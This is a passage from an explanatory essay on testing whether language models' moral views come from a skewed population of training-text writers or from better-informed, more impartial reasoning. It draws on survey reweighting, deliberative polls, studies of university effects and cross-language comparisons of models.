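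### Finding questions that discriminate

Existing surveys contain plenty of questions on which groups differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) draws on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew questions. It selected questions that two groups answered differently: 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* introduces a larger collection, SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and 70,000 records of how particular groups answered.

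The evaluator should calculate the predicted divergence for every question and keep questions whether the forecast is liberal, conservative or near zero. Selecting only questions on which groups disagree would leave out some of the most useful ones. The invented farming question, for example, was a useful test because the two groups had almost the same opinion on it.

The evaluator also needs a separate prediction based on the refinement explanation. People from both sides of the dispute should say which answer better information or more impartiality would favour, without seeing the model's answers or the survey results. If they can't agree, the question isn't useful here. Good questions to try are those where the writers' interests or habits conflict with impartiality, as they do on the degree question. Only some of the four subjects that first look promising turn out to be suitable.

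**Animals.** Most people eat meat, whether or not they write online, which gives both groups a reason to overlook animal suffering. In a 2018 Pew survey of Americans, nearly six in ten men favoured using animals in scientific research, while about six in ten women opposed it. If men write 86 per cent of the text instead of about half, the model should favour animal experiments by roughly 7 points more than the public does. A model that opposed them would contradict this prediction, although its writers' age or politics might still explain the answer. People who think human lives matter more than animals' may also deny that opposing the experiments is the more impartial view.

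A model's lean on animal rights also depends on how its developer trains it. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), ordinary reward models scored liberal statements about animal rights higher than conservative ones, while reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones showed no significant preference. If a tuned model strongly favoured animal rights, an evaluator would therefore need to check its base model before treating the answer as evidence about either moral refinement or skewed sampling.

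**Inheritance.** Graduates own more than other people on average and are more likely to inherit, so self-interest should turn them against inheritance tax. But many people whose families will never pay the tax also oppose it, and left-leaning graduates may favour it despite the cost to themselves. Because these influences conflict, only survey answers broken down by education and wealth can show what the writer profile predicts. If graduates were more opposed than other people, a model that favoured the tax would contradict the prediction. People who see inheritance as a family's right would still dispute that favouring the tax was an improvement.

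Professional authors and journalists earn money from copyright, while Wikipedia's editors give their work away and many programmers share code freely, so the writers have no single interest to test for. The general social surveys that would show how views differ between groups rarely include questions about copyright, so there is often no data to reweight to match the writers. The developer has an interest too, since much of the text that companies train models on is under copyright. An evaluator who used copyright questions would therefore have to separate those about AI from the rest.

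**Foreign aid** fails as a test for a simpler reason. American graduates have generally been more favourable to foreign aid than other Americans, and someone who gave foreigners' interests equal weight would probably want more of it too. A model that supports aid therefore fits both predictions, like the invented model on adoption. A narrower question might work better, such as whether rich countries should recruit doctors from poor ones. Graduates in rich countries benefit from this as patients and might approve of it more than an impartial person would, but the evaluator would need survey data to find out.

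Of the four questions, the one on animal experiments is the best starting point, because the breakdown exists and points against the liberal answer. But the forecast from a single trait is only 7 points, so the question can't settle the matter alone and belongs in a large set.

### Where the forecast can fail

Graduates who write a lot may have different opinions from graduates in general. If so, the forecast will be wrong even if the evaluator has every group's share right. On the invented degree question, 30 per cent of graduates were in favour. If 60 per cent of the graduates who write were in favour, perhaps because critics of the practice write about it more, the writers' average would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57 per cent. That is close to the model's 60 per cent, so there would be little left to explain. Hobart's argument that people who want change write more suggests that such differences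 could be common.

The evidence on how well text represents the groups connected with it is mixed. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) estimated people's values from Reddit posts. Its estimates for American states correlated at 0.63 with a survey of how religious each state was. But when the researchers extended the comparison to other values and to 32 countries, the estimates did not match the surveys. The researchers suggest that Reddit's users may differ from survey respondents, or that people react more strongly online.

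In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) had more success in the United States. They adapted models to particular news sites, television broadcasts and radio shows, and the models' answers predicted how each outlet's audience answered surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the news closely. This supports a link between a text and its readers' views, but an outlet's journalists may disagree with its audience on moral questions.

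The best remedy is to survey the writers themselves. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) used posts and demographic data from 1,000 members of a panel run by the polling company YouGov. If a panel like this also answered moral questions, an evaluator could weight each member's answers by how much they post and compare the result with a forecast based on the members' education and age. A large gap would show that frequent writers' moral views differ from those of other people of the same education and age.

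A second danger is choosing the weights after seeing the results. Someone who can adjust education, age, sex, religion and country can find a profile that fits almost any short list of answers. In the farming example, a non-religious share of 80 per cent fits the model's answer, but nothing in the example independently supports that figure. Someone who favours refinement can do the same by deciding what impartiality requires after the model has answered. Publishing both sets of predictions in advance prevents this. If the writer profile is too uncertain to fix in advance, the evaluator can fit the shares to half of the questions and test them on the other half.

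Using more questions also makes the estimate of the amplification factor more precise. Suppose the typical forecast is 7 points and the typical error is 20. With eight questions, the margin of error on the factor is about 2 either way, so an estimate of 2 is consistent with anything from 0, meaning no relationship, to 4. The margin is about 1 with 32 questions and about 0.45 with the 156 education questions in OpinionQA. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so the evaluator should draw them from many subjects.

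### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have run the whole test, which involves fixing a profile of the writers in advance, reweighting survey answers to match it, and comparing the resulting forecast with a model's moral answers. Several studies have done parts of it.

Xu and colleagues came close by comparing models with both survey respondents and training text. They used 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, and the views of at least 1,500 Americans on each case. They searched five public collections of text for documents about each case and had the model Llama 3 70B rate how much each document supported the Court's decision. They then asked eight models the survey questions, 30 times each. Only two of the models, both versions of an early OLMo, had trained on exactly the text in one of these collections, Dolma.

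The two OLMo models' answers correlated with Dolma's at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with those of the public, the Democrats or the Republicans. This is better evidence than a shared lean to the left, because two sources that merely leaned left should also have resembled the Democrats. But it doesn't show that OLMo learned its answers from particular documents. Most of the other models also matched Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training text is unknown, and the models' training collections may have similar leanings. With only 32 cases, the true correlation for the 0.63 result could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80.

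The study also shows how to compare two explanations statistically. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an open collection similar to its training text, and 0.48 with Democrats. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between these correlations, so the higher one is not good evidence that the text explained the model's answers better. They used the Williams test because both correlations depend on the same 32 answers from the model and so tend to rise and fall together. An evaluator should use a test of this kind when comparing a forecast based on writers with one based on impartiality.

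This result suggests a weakness in the reweighting method. If party members' survey answers don't resemble what OLMo learned from its text, a forecast that mixes those answers would probably be less accurate than a count of the documents. Frequent writers may differ from their party's voters, or the text may contain many legal arguments and news reports that don't express anyone's own opinion. Where the text is public, a count like the one by Ceron and colleagues is therefore a useful check on the forecast. If the forecast and the count disagree, the writers probably differ from the groups they belong to. If they agree but the model differs from both, the cause is more likely to be the model's own processing or its tuning.

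*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of which groups models resemble. It compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, using 47 questions and 15 social and demographic traits. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people and with people from more Western countries. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as all 15 traits together, and country and traits combined explained considerably more than either did alone.

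Wightman and colleagues also reweighted respondents to see whether countries differed in their agreement with the models only because they had different mixes of people. The mix didn't fully explain the differences. A writer profile that includes education and religion but not country would therefore miss much of what separates people who agree with the models from people who don't. The researchers didn't test the skew explanation itself because they had no estimate of who wrote the models' training text.

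In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) used each language's share of the world's websites as a measure of how much its speakers write. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country would, for 21 pairs of country and language. Website share accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy and 72 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo's. However, a model can imitate a country's citizens well without sharing their views when it answers for itself.

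An evaluator could already run the full test on OLMo 3, since its training text and base model are public. The evaluator would choose a few hundred OpinionQA questions from many subjects, estimate the writer profile from a sample of documents and publish the forecasts before collecting any answers. The evaluator would then classify the opinions expressed in the documents on the same questions to find out whether an error in the forecast came from the writers or from the model. Estimating who wrote millions of anonymous web pages would be the hardest part, so the forecast should include a wide margin of error.

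## Separating what the writers know from the group they belong to

If a model's answers differ from the public's by about as much as its writers' education, age and religion predict, the evaluator has good reason to think that the model copied its writers. The evaluator still has to find out whether the writers hold their views because of what they have learned or only because their friends hold them.

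The simplest check compares people who have the same education but know different amounts about the subject. Suppose 60 per cent of graduates reject smacking, compared with 40 per cent of non-graduates. Knowledge probably explains the gap if graduates who have never heard of the research reject smacking no more often than equally uninformed non-graduates, and well-informed people in both groups reject it more often. If graduates reject it at the same high rate whether or not they know the research, their opinion probably comes from their upbringing or the people around them.

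### Estimating what an informed public would think

Political scientists extend this comparison to whole populations. They use the term "enlightened preference" for the opinion a person would hold with full information. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, by Scott Althaus, quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition, which includes what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". No survey can give people that knowledge, so researchers estimate what people would think if they got every answer right in a quiz.

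The economist Bryan Caplan explains the method in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. A survey tests people's political knowledge, for instance by asking how many senators each state has, and records which policies they favour and the usual personal details. A regression then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people with the same recorded traits, and how it varies with each trait among people with the same level of knowledge. Finally, the researcher uses the regression to predict what each respondent would think if they had a perfect quiz score but the same other traits, and averages the predictions. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter used a version of this method in their 1996 book on what Americans know about politics.

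Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He found that low and uneven knowledge often made polls misrepresent the public. On some issues the public looked more progressive than it would have if everyone were well informed, and on others more conservative. An evaluator therefore can't assume that information makes people more liberal.

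Suppose, as an invented example, that a regression on opposition to smacking gives a coefficient of 0.15 for knowledge of the research, measured from 0 to 1, and 0.05 for having a degree. If the public's average knowledge is 0.4, raising it to 1 would increase opposition by 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 percentage points. Giving degrees to the 65 per cent who have none would add 0.65 × 0.05, or 3.25 points. If the model differs from the public by 30 points, these two changes explain only 12.25 of them. The evaluator would have to explain the other 17.75 by exaggeration, tuning by the developer, some trait the survey missed or the model's own refinement.

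We can also use the same coefficients to explain why the writers differ from the public. Suppose the writers' average knowledge is 0.7 and 70 per cent of them have degrees. The table shows how much more we would expect them to oppose smacking than the public does, first with these coefficients and then with the two swapped.

| Coefficients | From knowledge | From degrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
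| Knowledge 0.15, degree 0.05 | 4.5 points | 1.75 points | 6.25 points |
| Knowledge 0.05, degree 0.15 | 1.5 points | 5.25 points | 6.75 points |

A model that copied its writers would give almost the same answers in both cases. But knowledge accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference in the first and less than a quarter in the second, so the first fits inherited refinement much better. The coefficient for knowledge could also be negative, meaning that informed people are less opposed to smacking than uninformed people of the same education. It would then be hard to argue that the writers' opposition came from the research.

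The quiz may favour some groups, which would weaken the method. Someone who can name the Supreme Court's justices doesn't necessarily know anything about raising children, and a single mother on benefits knows things about welfare that few quizzes cover. People who guess also score higher than equally knowledgeable people who admit they don't know, unless the quiz penalises wrong answers. For a moral question, the evaluator needs a quiz on the facts in dispute, written with help from both sides.

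Unmeasured traits are harder to adjust for. Suppose a habit of questioning authority makes people 20 points more likely to oppose smacking, and that 60 per cent of people with a perfect knowledge score have this habit, compared with 10 per cent of those who score zero. If a regression leaves out the habit, its coefficient on knowledge will be too high by 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10. If the estimated coefficient was 0.15, the true one is 0.05, and informing the whole public would increase opposition by 3 points instead of 9.

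### What happens when the same people learn more

An experiment avoids this problem if it asks the same people the same questions before and after informing them, since their upbringing and temperament stay the same. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for this purpose in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together for small-group discussions and sessions with opposing experts, then survey them again.

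The best-known recent example is America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in moderated groups of about 13. Nobody voted in public, and the final questionnaire was confidential, which reduced the pressure to agree with the group. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without deliberating, and their opinions barely changed.

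The organisers have since held similar events elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of all participants in favour of each proposal before and after deliberation. The 2019 figures come from the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*. The figures for 430 first-time voters come from the Stanford Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024). The last column, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), covers 175 voters in Pennsylvania, with 502 controls. The wording of some proposals differed between events. A dash means the summary gives no figure.

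| Proposal | 2019, national | 2024, first-time voters | 2025, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 45 → 25 | – | ended at 45 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 37 → 22 | – | about 43 throughout |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 60 → 80 | – | 25 → 50 |
| Protect people brought to the US illegally as children | 65 → 79 | – | 45 → 56 |
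| Minimum wage of $15 an hour | 54 → 39 | 62 → 48 | – |
| Free tuition at public universities | 47 → 43 | 66 → 56 | 60 → 46 |
| A publicly funded bond for every newborn | 43 → 13 | – | 45 → 34 |

On immigration, the 2019 participants became more liberal, moving towards the side most models would probably take. On wages, tuition and bonds, they moved away from the left. Much of that shift came from Democrats, whose support for the bonds fell from 62 to 21 per cent, largely because of the cost. Views on health care moved in both directions, with support falling both for a universal Medicare programme and for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-insurance law.

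In the training collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, documents leaned left more strongly on welfare and public spending than on immigration. A model that follows its training text should therefore lean further left on spending than on immigration, while a model whose views resemble those of the 2019 deliberators should lean further left on immigration. An evaluator could put the original proposals to a model and see which pattern its answers fit. The comparison is rough, because "more welfare" in general is easier to support than a specific scheme with a stated cost. It would still be more informative than asking whether deliberation makes people more liberal, because that question has no single answer.

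Hardly any of these proposals concern the moral questions on which models and the public differ most visibly, such as religion, sexuality and the upbringing of children. One exception is abortion. In 2024, 78 per cent of the first-time voters opposed a national ban on medication abortion beforehand, and 80 per cent did afterwards. Researchers have also looked at informed opinion on capital punishment, the subject of the worked case below.

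It is also unclear whether information changed the participants' minds. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) repeats an explanation from Fishkin's book: many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, and the discussions brought out that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. If this explanation is right, the change in views would be a clear case of refinement.

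However, the measured gain in knowledge looks too small to account for the change. On a seven-question quiz, the participants' average score rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the control group's rose by one point. With the coefficient of 0.15 from the smacking example, a 14-point gain in knowledge would move opinion by about 2 points, but support for making undocumented immigrants leave fell by 20. A fall that large would require a coefficient of about 1.4 in size, which is impossible on these scales because going from no knowledge to full knowledge would then change support by more than 100 points. The quiz was narrow, though, and may have missed the facts that mattered to people. The questions the organisers mention were about topics such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains.

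Fishkin and colleagues report that earlier deliberative polls found little or no change of opinion among people who only received information. They think that people also need to weigh the arguments with others who disagree. Many participants in Dallas had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences came up in the discussions. Hearing about a neighbour's fear of deportation might count as refinement under Firth's condition of vivid imagination. It might also be a one-sided influence if nobody in the room could speak as personally for workers who had lost wages to competition. Participants also rated the other party 13 or 14 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer" than before, and people may concede more to opponents they have come to like.

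The Pennsylvania results are another reason for caution. Deliberation again made people more favourable to visas for low-skilled workers, but it did not change their views on refugees, and 45 per cent still wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first, compared with 25 per cent after the 2019 event. If good information and discussion reliably led to one answer, the two groups should probably have ended closer together, although voters in one state may differ from the nation and circumstances changed in six years. The 2019 changes did not all last, either. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, asks students why the participants "ultimately went back to their old views", while Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded but large differences in voting intention remained more than a year later. People may have forgotten the facts or gone home to friends who never shared their new opinions.

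The organisers' experiments support inherited refinement on some immigration questions but count against it on several economic ones. Anyone who uses the immigration result to defend a model's views should also accept the result on the minimum wage.

### Whether university changes people's moral views

Most people who wrote the training text spent years in education. But if liberal teenagers are more likely to go to university, what the writers learned there may not have affected their moral views at all.

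Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in Britain in a single week of that year. He measured how much each person's political values changed after getting a degree, and compared this with changes among people who did not get one. Anything fixed about a person, such as their parents' politics, cannot produce the change. Writing for LSE, Scott says that liberal people are more likely to choose university and that university also changes them. According to Times Higher Education, he found that a degree reduced authoritarianism and racial prejudice but made people more right-wing on economics.

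Elizabeth Simon compared British siblings, using household surveys from 1994 to 2020. Siblings share their parents and usually their neighbourhood, so comparing a graduate with a sibling who has no degree gives better evidence of university's effect than comparing strangers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of graduates and 60 per cent of other people favour adoption by same-sex couples, but the difference within families is only 5 points. Then 15 of the 20 points would come from the kinds of family that graduates grow up in. Times Higher Education reports that Simon concluded the link between university and liberal values is "largely spurious", with only a modest direct effect on attitudes.

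Scott's design cannot rule out other changes that come with a degree, such as moving to a city. In Simon's, the graduates may have persuaded their siblings, which would hide part of the effect. Simon also points out, in an article for LSE, that a degree may change opinions indirectly, by leading to better pay and more secure jobs. If graduates become more tolerant because they no longer worry about money, or more supportive of markets because they earn more, university has changed their views without giving them better reasons.

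The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. A PoliticsHome column describes the differences in both as small to vanishing and notes that both found university made people more right-wing on the economy. Simon even found that the direct effect of university was to make people less environmentally friendly. The effects of attending a British university therefore don't closely match the general liberalism of educated writers. They match better on authoritarianism and race, where Scott's results point in the same direction as the models' answers.

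Even if university had a large effect on students' views, we still wouldn't know why. Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025), in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?*, accept that a degree tends to make students more socially liberal, but observe that little is known about the reasons. An evaluator would want to know whether students change most when they learn facts relevant to the question or when they make liberal friends. For smacking, the evaluator could survey psychology and engineering students at the same universities before and after their degrees. If opposition to smacking grew much more among the psychology students, and mainly among those who had studied child development, inherited refinement would be the better explanation. If both groups changed equally, their social surroundings would be a more likely cause.

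### Which side has more arguments about harm and fairness

Opinions can also spread because of the kind of argument that supports them, according to a model Pontus Strimling and colleagues proposed in 2019. They asked people which kinds of argument apply to each side of each moral issue. Nearly everyone treats harm and fairness as morally relevant, but liberals give much less weight to authority, loyalty and purity, so arguments based on those persuade fewer people. In discussion, more people should therefore switch to the side with the advantage on harm and fairness than away from it, and opinion should move fastest where that advantage is largest.

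Suppose 70 per cent of people say that arguments about harm or fairness support allowing same-sex marriage, and 20 per cent say they support banning it. The advantage is 50 points. If the figures for euthanasia are 50 and 45, the advantage is only 5 points and opinion should change slowly. Stockholm University reports that the researchers studied 74 issues and that the real results fit this pattern. Americans' views of gay rights changed quickly, while views of euthanasia and pornography, where both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness, changed more slowly.

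Later work supports the mechanism in part. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. In a summary by the Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate. The evidence from ordinary conversation is more mixed. In two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that frequent political discussion made little difference to conservatives' views on moral issues, but liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal views, perhaps because they mostly talk to other liberals.

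A language model learns from a lot of argument, so it could pick up this tilt even if the people who wrote its training text were a fair sample of the public. Its views should then differ most from the public's on issues where one side has a big advantage on harm and fairness. In the moral ratings that Kirgis collected, models judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than people did and disloyalty more leniently, which is at least consistent with this.

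An evaluator can test the idea by adding each issue's argument advantage to the forecast based on who the writers are. Euthanasia would be a useful test case because non-religious writers generally favour it, but neither side has much of an argument advantage. If a model supported euthanasia as firmly as same-sex marriage, the writers' secular outlook would explain its view better than the balance of arguments would. The advantage is also easier to measure than it sounds, because people in different populations connect the same moral arguments to the same opinions, as Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*.

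If argument advantage predicted the divergences, admirers of the language models would have a reasonable case. Views that win over people on every side, for reasons every side accepts, look more like moral refinement than one social group's habits do. But the argument-advantage model predicts which arguments will persuade people, and a persuasive argument can be bad. A conservative could reply that loyalty and reverence matter and that liberals are wrong not to respond to them. On this view, liberal positions slowly gain support because conservatives do respond to the considerations that move liberals. Opinion would move in the same direction whether this explanation or moral refinement were correct.

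### Disagreement among informed people

All these methods are based on the idea that information might bring the public closer to the writers' view, but some moral disagreements may not depend on facts at all. In the 2019 experiment, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, but large gaps remained. Afterwards, 40 per cent of Republicans still wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying, while 78 per cent of Democrats were opposed. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, the gap between the parties' average ratings grew slightly, though the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

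Some of this disagreement might disappear with more information, since the participants still got 40 per cent of the quiz wrong. The evaluator can check this by looking only at people who agree on the relevant facts. Suppose two parents accept the same estimate of how much smacking harms children. One thinks any avoidable harm makes smacking wrong, and the other thinks parents have a right to discipline their children as they see fit unless the harm is serious. Research confirming the estimate would not resolve their disagreement.

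If most of the dispute is like this, the average opinion of a fully informed public is a misleading standard, because it depends on how many people of each kind that public includes. A model's agreement with the first parent doesn't show that the model is better informed than the second. Its defenders would have to argue that the first parent is more impartial or more consistent, and the second parent may well dispute that too.

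## Checking whether the divergence holds across cultures and languages

Most of the evidence on what informed people think comes from the United States and Britain, but people consult language models in nearly every country. If a model's moral views come from better information or more impartiality, they shouldn't depend much on the language of the question. Researchers check this in three ways, often without distinguishing them. They ask one model the same question in several languages, compare models built in different countries, or compare a model's answers with the majority view in each country.

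Agreement in the first two checks may come only from shared training text. In the third check, a model that always gives the same answer will be more liberal than some publics and less liberal than others, regardless of where that answer came from.

The table uses invented figures to make the predictions easier to compare. It gives the percentage of people who reject smacking in three countries, and how often a model would reject it in each country's language under different explanations. The last column is based on the assumption that refinement favours rejecting smacking.

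| Country | Public | Local writers, and a model that copies them | Model that copies writers in English | Model with a refined view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 75% | 90% |

A model that rejects smacking equally often in all three languages is evidently not copying local writers. But it could be copying writers in English and exaggerating their majority view. If 75 per cent of them reject smacking, such a model could easily reject it 90 per cent of the time. Answers that vary with the views of local writers would fit pure skew or inherited refinement, but not own refinement.

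Country C is the most useful of the three, because most of its writers accept smacking and most of its public does not. A model that copied the writers would be less opposed to smacking than the public, which is the opposite of the divergence in countries A and B.

### One model in several languages

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey questions and found its answers closest to those of Western publics. Asking in English could explain this. Atari later said that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and Spanish questions and that the results hardly changed, according to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, which gives no figures. Spanish is also a weak test, since much Spanish text comes from countries with fairly liberal publics, and Uruguay was one of the two countries closest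 to GPT in the original analysis. Amharic or Urdu would be a stronger test, because Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the countries furthest from GPT.

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compares two American models, GPT and Llama, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Qwen. Han and Liu asked each model 260 World Values Survey questions 300 times in English, in the simplified characters of mainland China and in the traditional characters of Taiwan. On most questions, a model's English and Chinese answers overlapped heavily, but on some they differed a lot. The answers grouped more by language than by model, so an American and a Chinese model answering in English generally resembled each other more than either resembled itself answering in Chinese.

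This suggests that models reflect the views of people who write in each language, but their answers in simplified and traditional Chinese were nearly identical on most questions. Taiwan, which uses traditional characters, has a free press and legal same-sex marriage, and mainland China, which uses simplified characters, has neither. If the models closely reflected the views of writers in each place, their answers should have differed between the scripts. The models may handle the scripts as one language and draw on the same text for both.

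Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages on a narrower set of questions. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how justifiable 13 actions are, including divorce, abortion, taking bribes and political violence, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country in two international surveys, they asked each question ten times in the languages the interviewers had used there and averaged the answers. The model's answers varied with the language, but this variation didn't make them match local opinion. They came closest to it in English-speaking and Western European countries.

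Publics everywhere gave political violence similarly low ratings, while the model's ratings varied widely by language. A model with a refined view of political violence should rate it the same in every language, but so should a model that copies a worldwide consensus. The variation therefore doesn't favour skewed sampling over refinement. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret "political violence" as, for instance, a riot in one language and an assassination in another.

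The strongest evidence that local text can change a model's answers comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They chose 37 countries that are each home to more than 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked two OpenAI models and two Claude models 4,941 political questions, about 134 per country, in the local language and in English. A language model then judged which of the two answers was more favourable to the country. The less free a country's press was, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or the local-language answer was slightly less favourable. The pattern persisted when the comparison language was Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

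A correlation across 37 countries could have other causes, so Waight and colleagues also studied China in detail. In a large public collection of web text, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents shared long stretches of wording with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. An evaluator who built a writer profile from a list of websites would therefore miss most of the state's contribution.

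The researchers then trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that the country is a democracy.

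Answers from commercial models are consistent with this. When nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics, they picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time. When a language model judged the answers about Chinese politics, it picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus.

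If more capable models were better at correcting for a one-sided source, the figures should have fallen as the models improved. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but these results count against the idea that greater capability removes the effect of skewed text. But the questions were about leaders and institutions, and official news about a party congress could influence a model's answers to them without shaping its views on marriage or smacking.

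### Models built in different countries

If the divergence came from developers' own values, models from different countries should differ in their moral views. If it came only from skewed sampling, the models should differ only if their developers trained them on different text. If it came from moral refinement, the models should agree, at least when they are equally capable.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* uses two questionnaires to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. About 500 people in each country had answered the first, which has 36 statements about moral values. For the second, 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans had answered 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, casual sex and euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers gave each questionnaire to every model 20 times and measured how closely the pattern of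 the model's answers matched each person's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. By the published estimates, the models' similarity to Americans on the survey questions exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.32 for the American models and 0.29 for the Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap. But that questionnaire distinguishes the two publics poorly, since even the Chinese sample's average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The gap was much larger for every model than for that Chinese average, so the finding isn't just an artefact, though the survey questions are better evidence.

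The language of the question had more effect than the developer's country. On the survey questions, asking in the respondents' own language raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042 on average, while having a developer from their country raised it by 0.008. Switching from English to Chinese made a model more similar to Chinese respondents and less similar to Americans. This noticeably narrowed the gap between its similarity to the two groups, by about 0.08, but most of the gap remained.

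Views on homosexuality, casual sex and the physical punishment of children were among the largest contributors to the gap. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of physically punishing children. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although China's government requires the country's models to promote socialist values. It seems unlikely that ten Chinese developers deliberately trained their models to hold American views on sex.

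An earlier comparison suggests the opposite. Xuelin Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* objects that the study's only human benchmark was a group of 30 Chinese university students. The study also covered only four models. If the early Chinese models were more distinctive, their successors may have converged with American models for reasons unrelated to moral insight, such as training on more English text or on text that American models had written.

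### How a model differs from each local majority

Comparing a model with the publics of many countries shows whose opinions it resembles and, on particular questions, can show which way it differs from them. If the model copies Western writers, its answers should match public opinion less closely in countries whose cultures differ more from the West. Refined moral views should sometimes contradict Western majorities too, since no public is free of error and self-interest.

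Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 GPT answers to each of 262 survey items and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Among the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, more distant countries tended to be less similar to GPT (a correlation of −0.70). Distance statistically accounted for about half of the variation in similarity.

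Skew predicts this pattern, but the pattern is also compatible with inherited refinement. Similarity to GPT also correlated with the share of people who use the internet (0.69), and with national income and the United Nations' index of human development (both 0.85). These correlations are consistent with two opposing interpretations. Richer countries have more universities and fewer people in fear of hunger, and a defender of Western opinion could say that both help people to think impartially. A critic could answer that wealth changes what suits people, so that tolerating divorce causes less hardship where women have their own incomes.

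GPT was an outlier among all the human populations on two of the main dimensions along which countries' answers vary, so its answers were not simply those of a typical Westerner. Moral refinement, tuning, or the uniformity of the model's answers could each explain this.

Averages over 262 items can also hide differences between subjects. Vicario and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini condemned bribes, tax evasion, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost completely in every language, and was much stricter about them than most publics. A liberal lean can't explain this, but impartiality might, since people who cheat gain at other people's expense. However, hardly anyone publishes a defence of bribery, even in places where many people pay bribes, so a model that learned from what people write, rather than from what they admit to an interviewer, would be just as strict.

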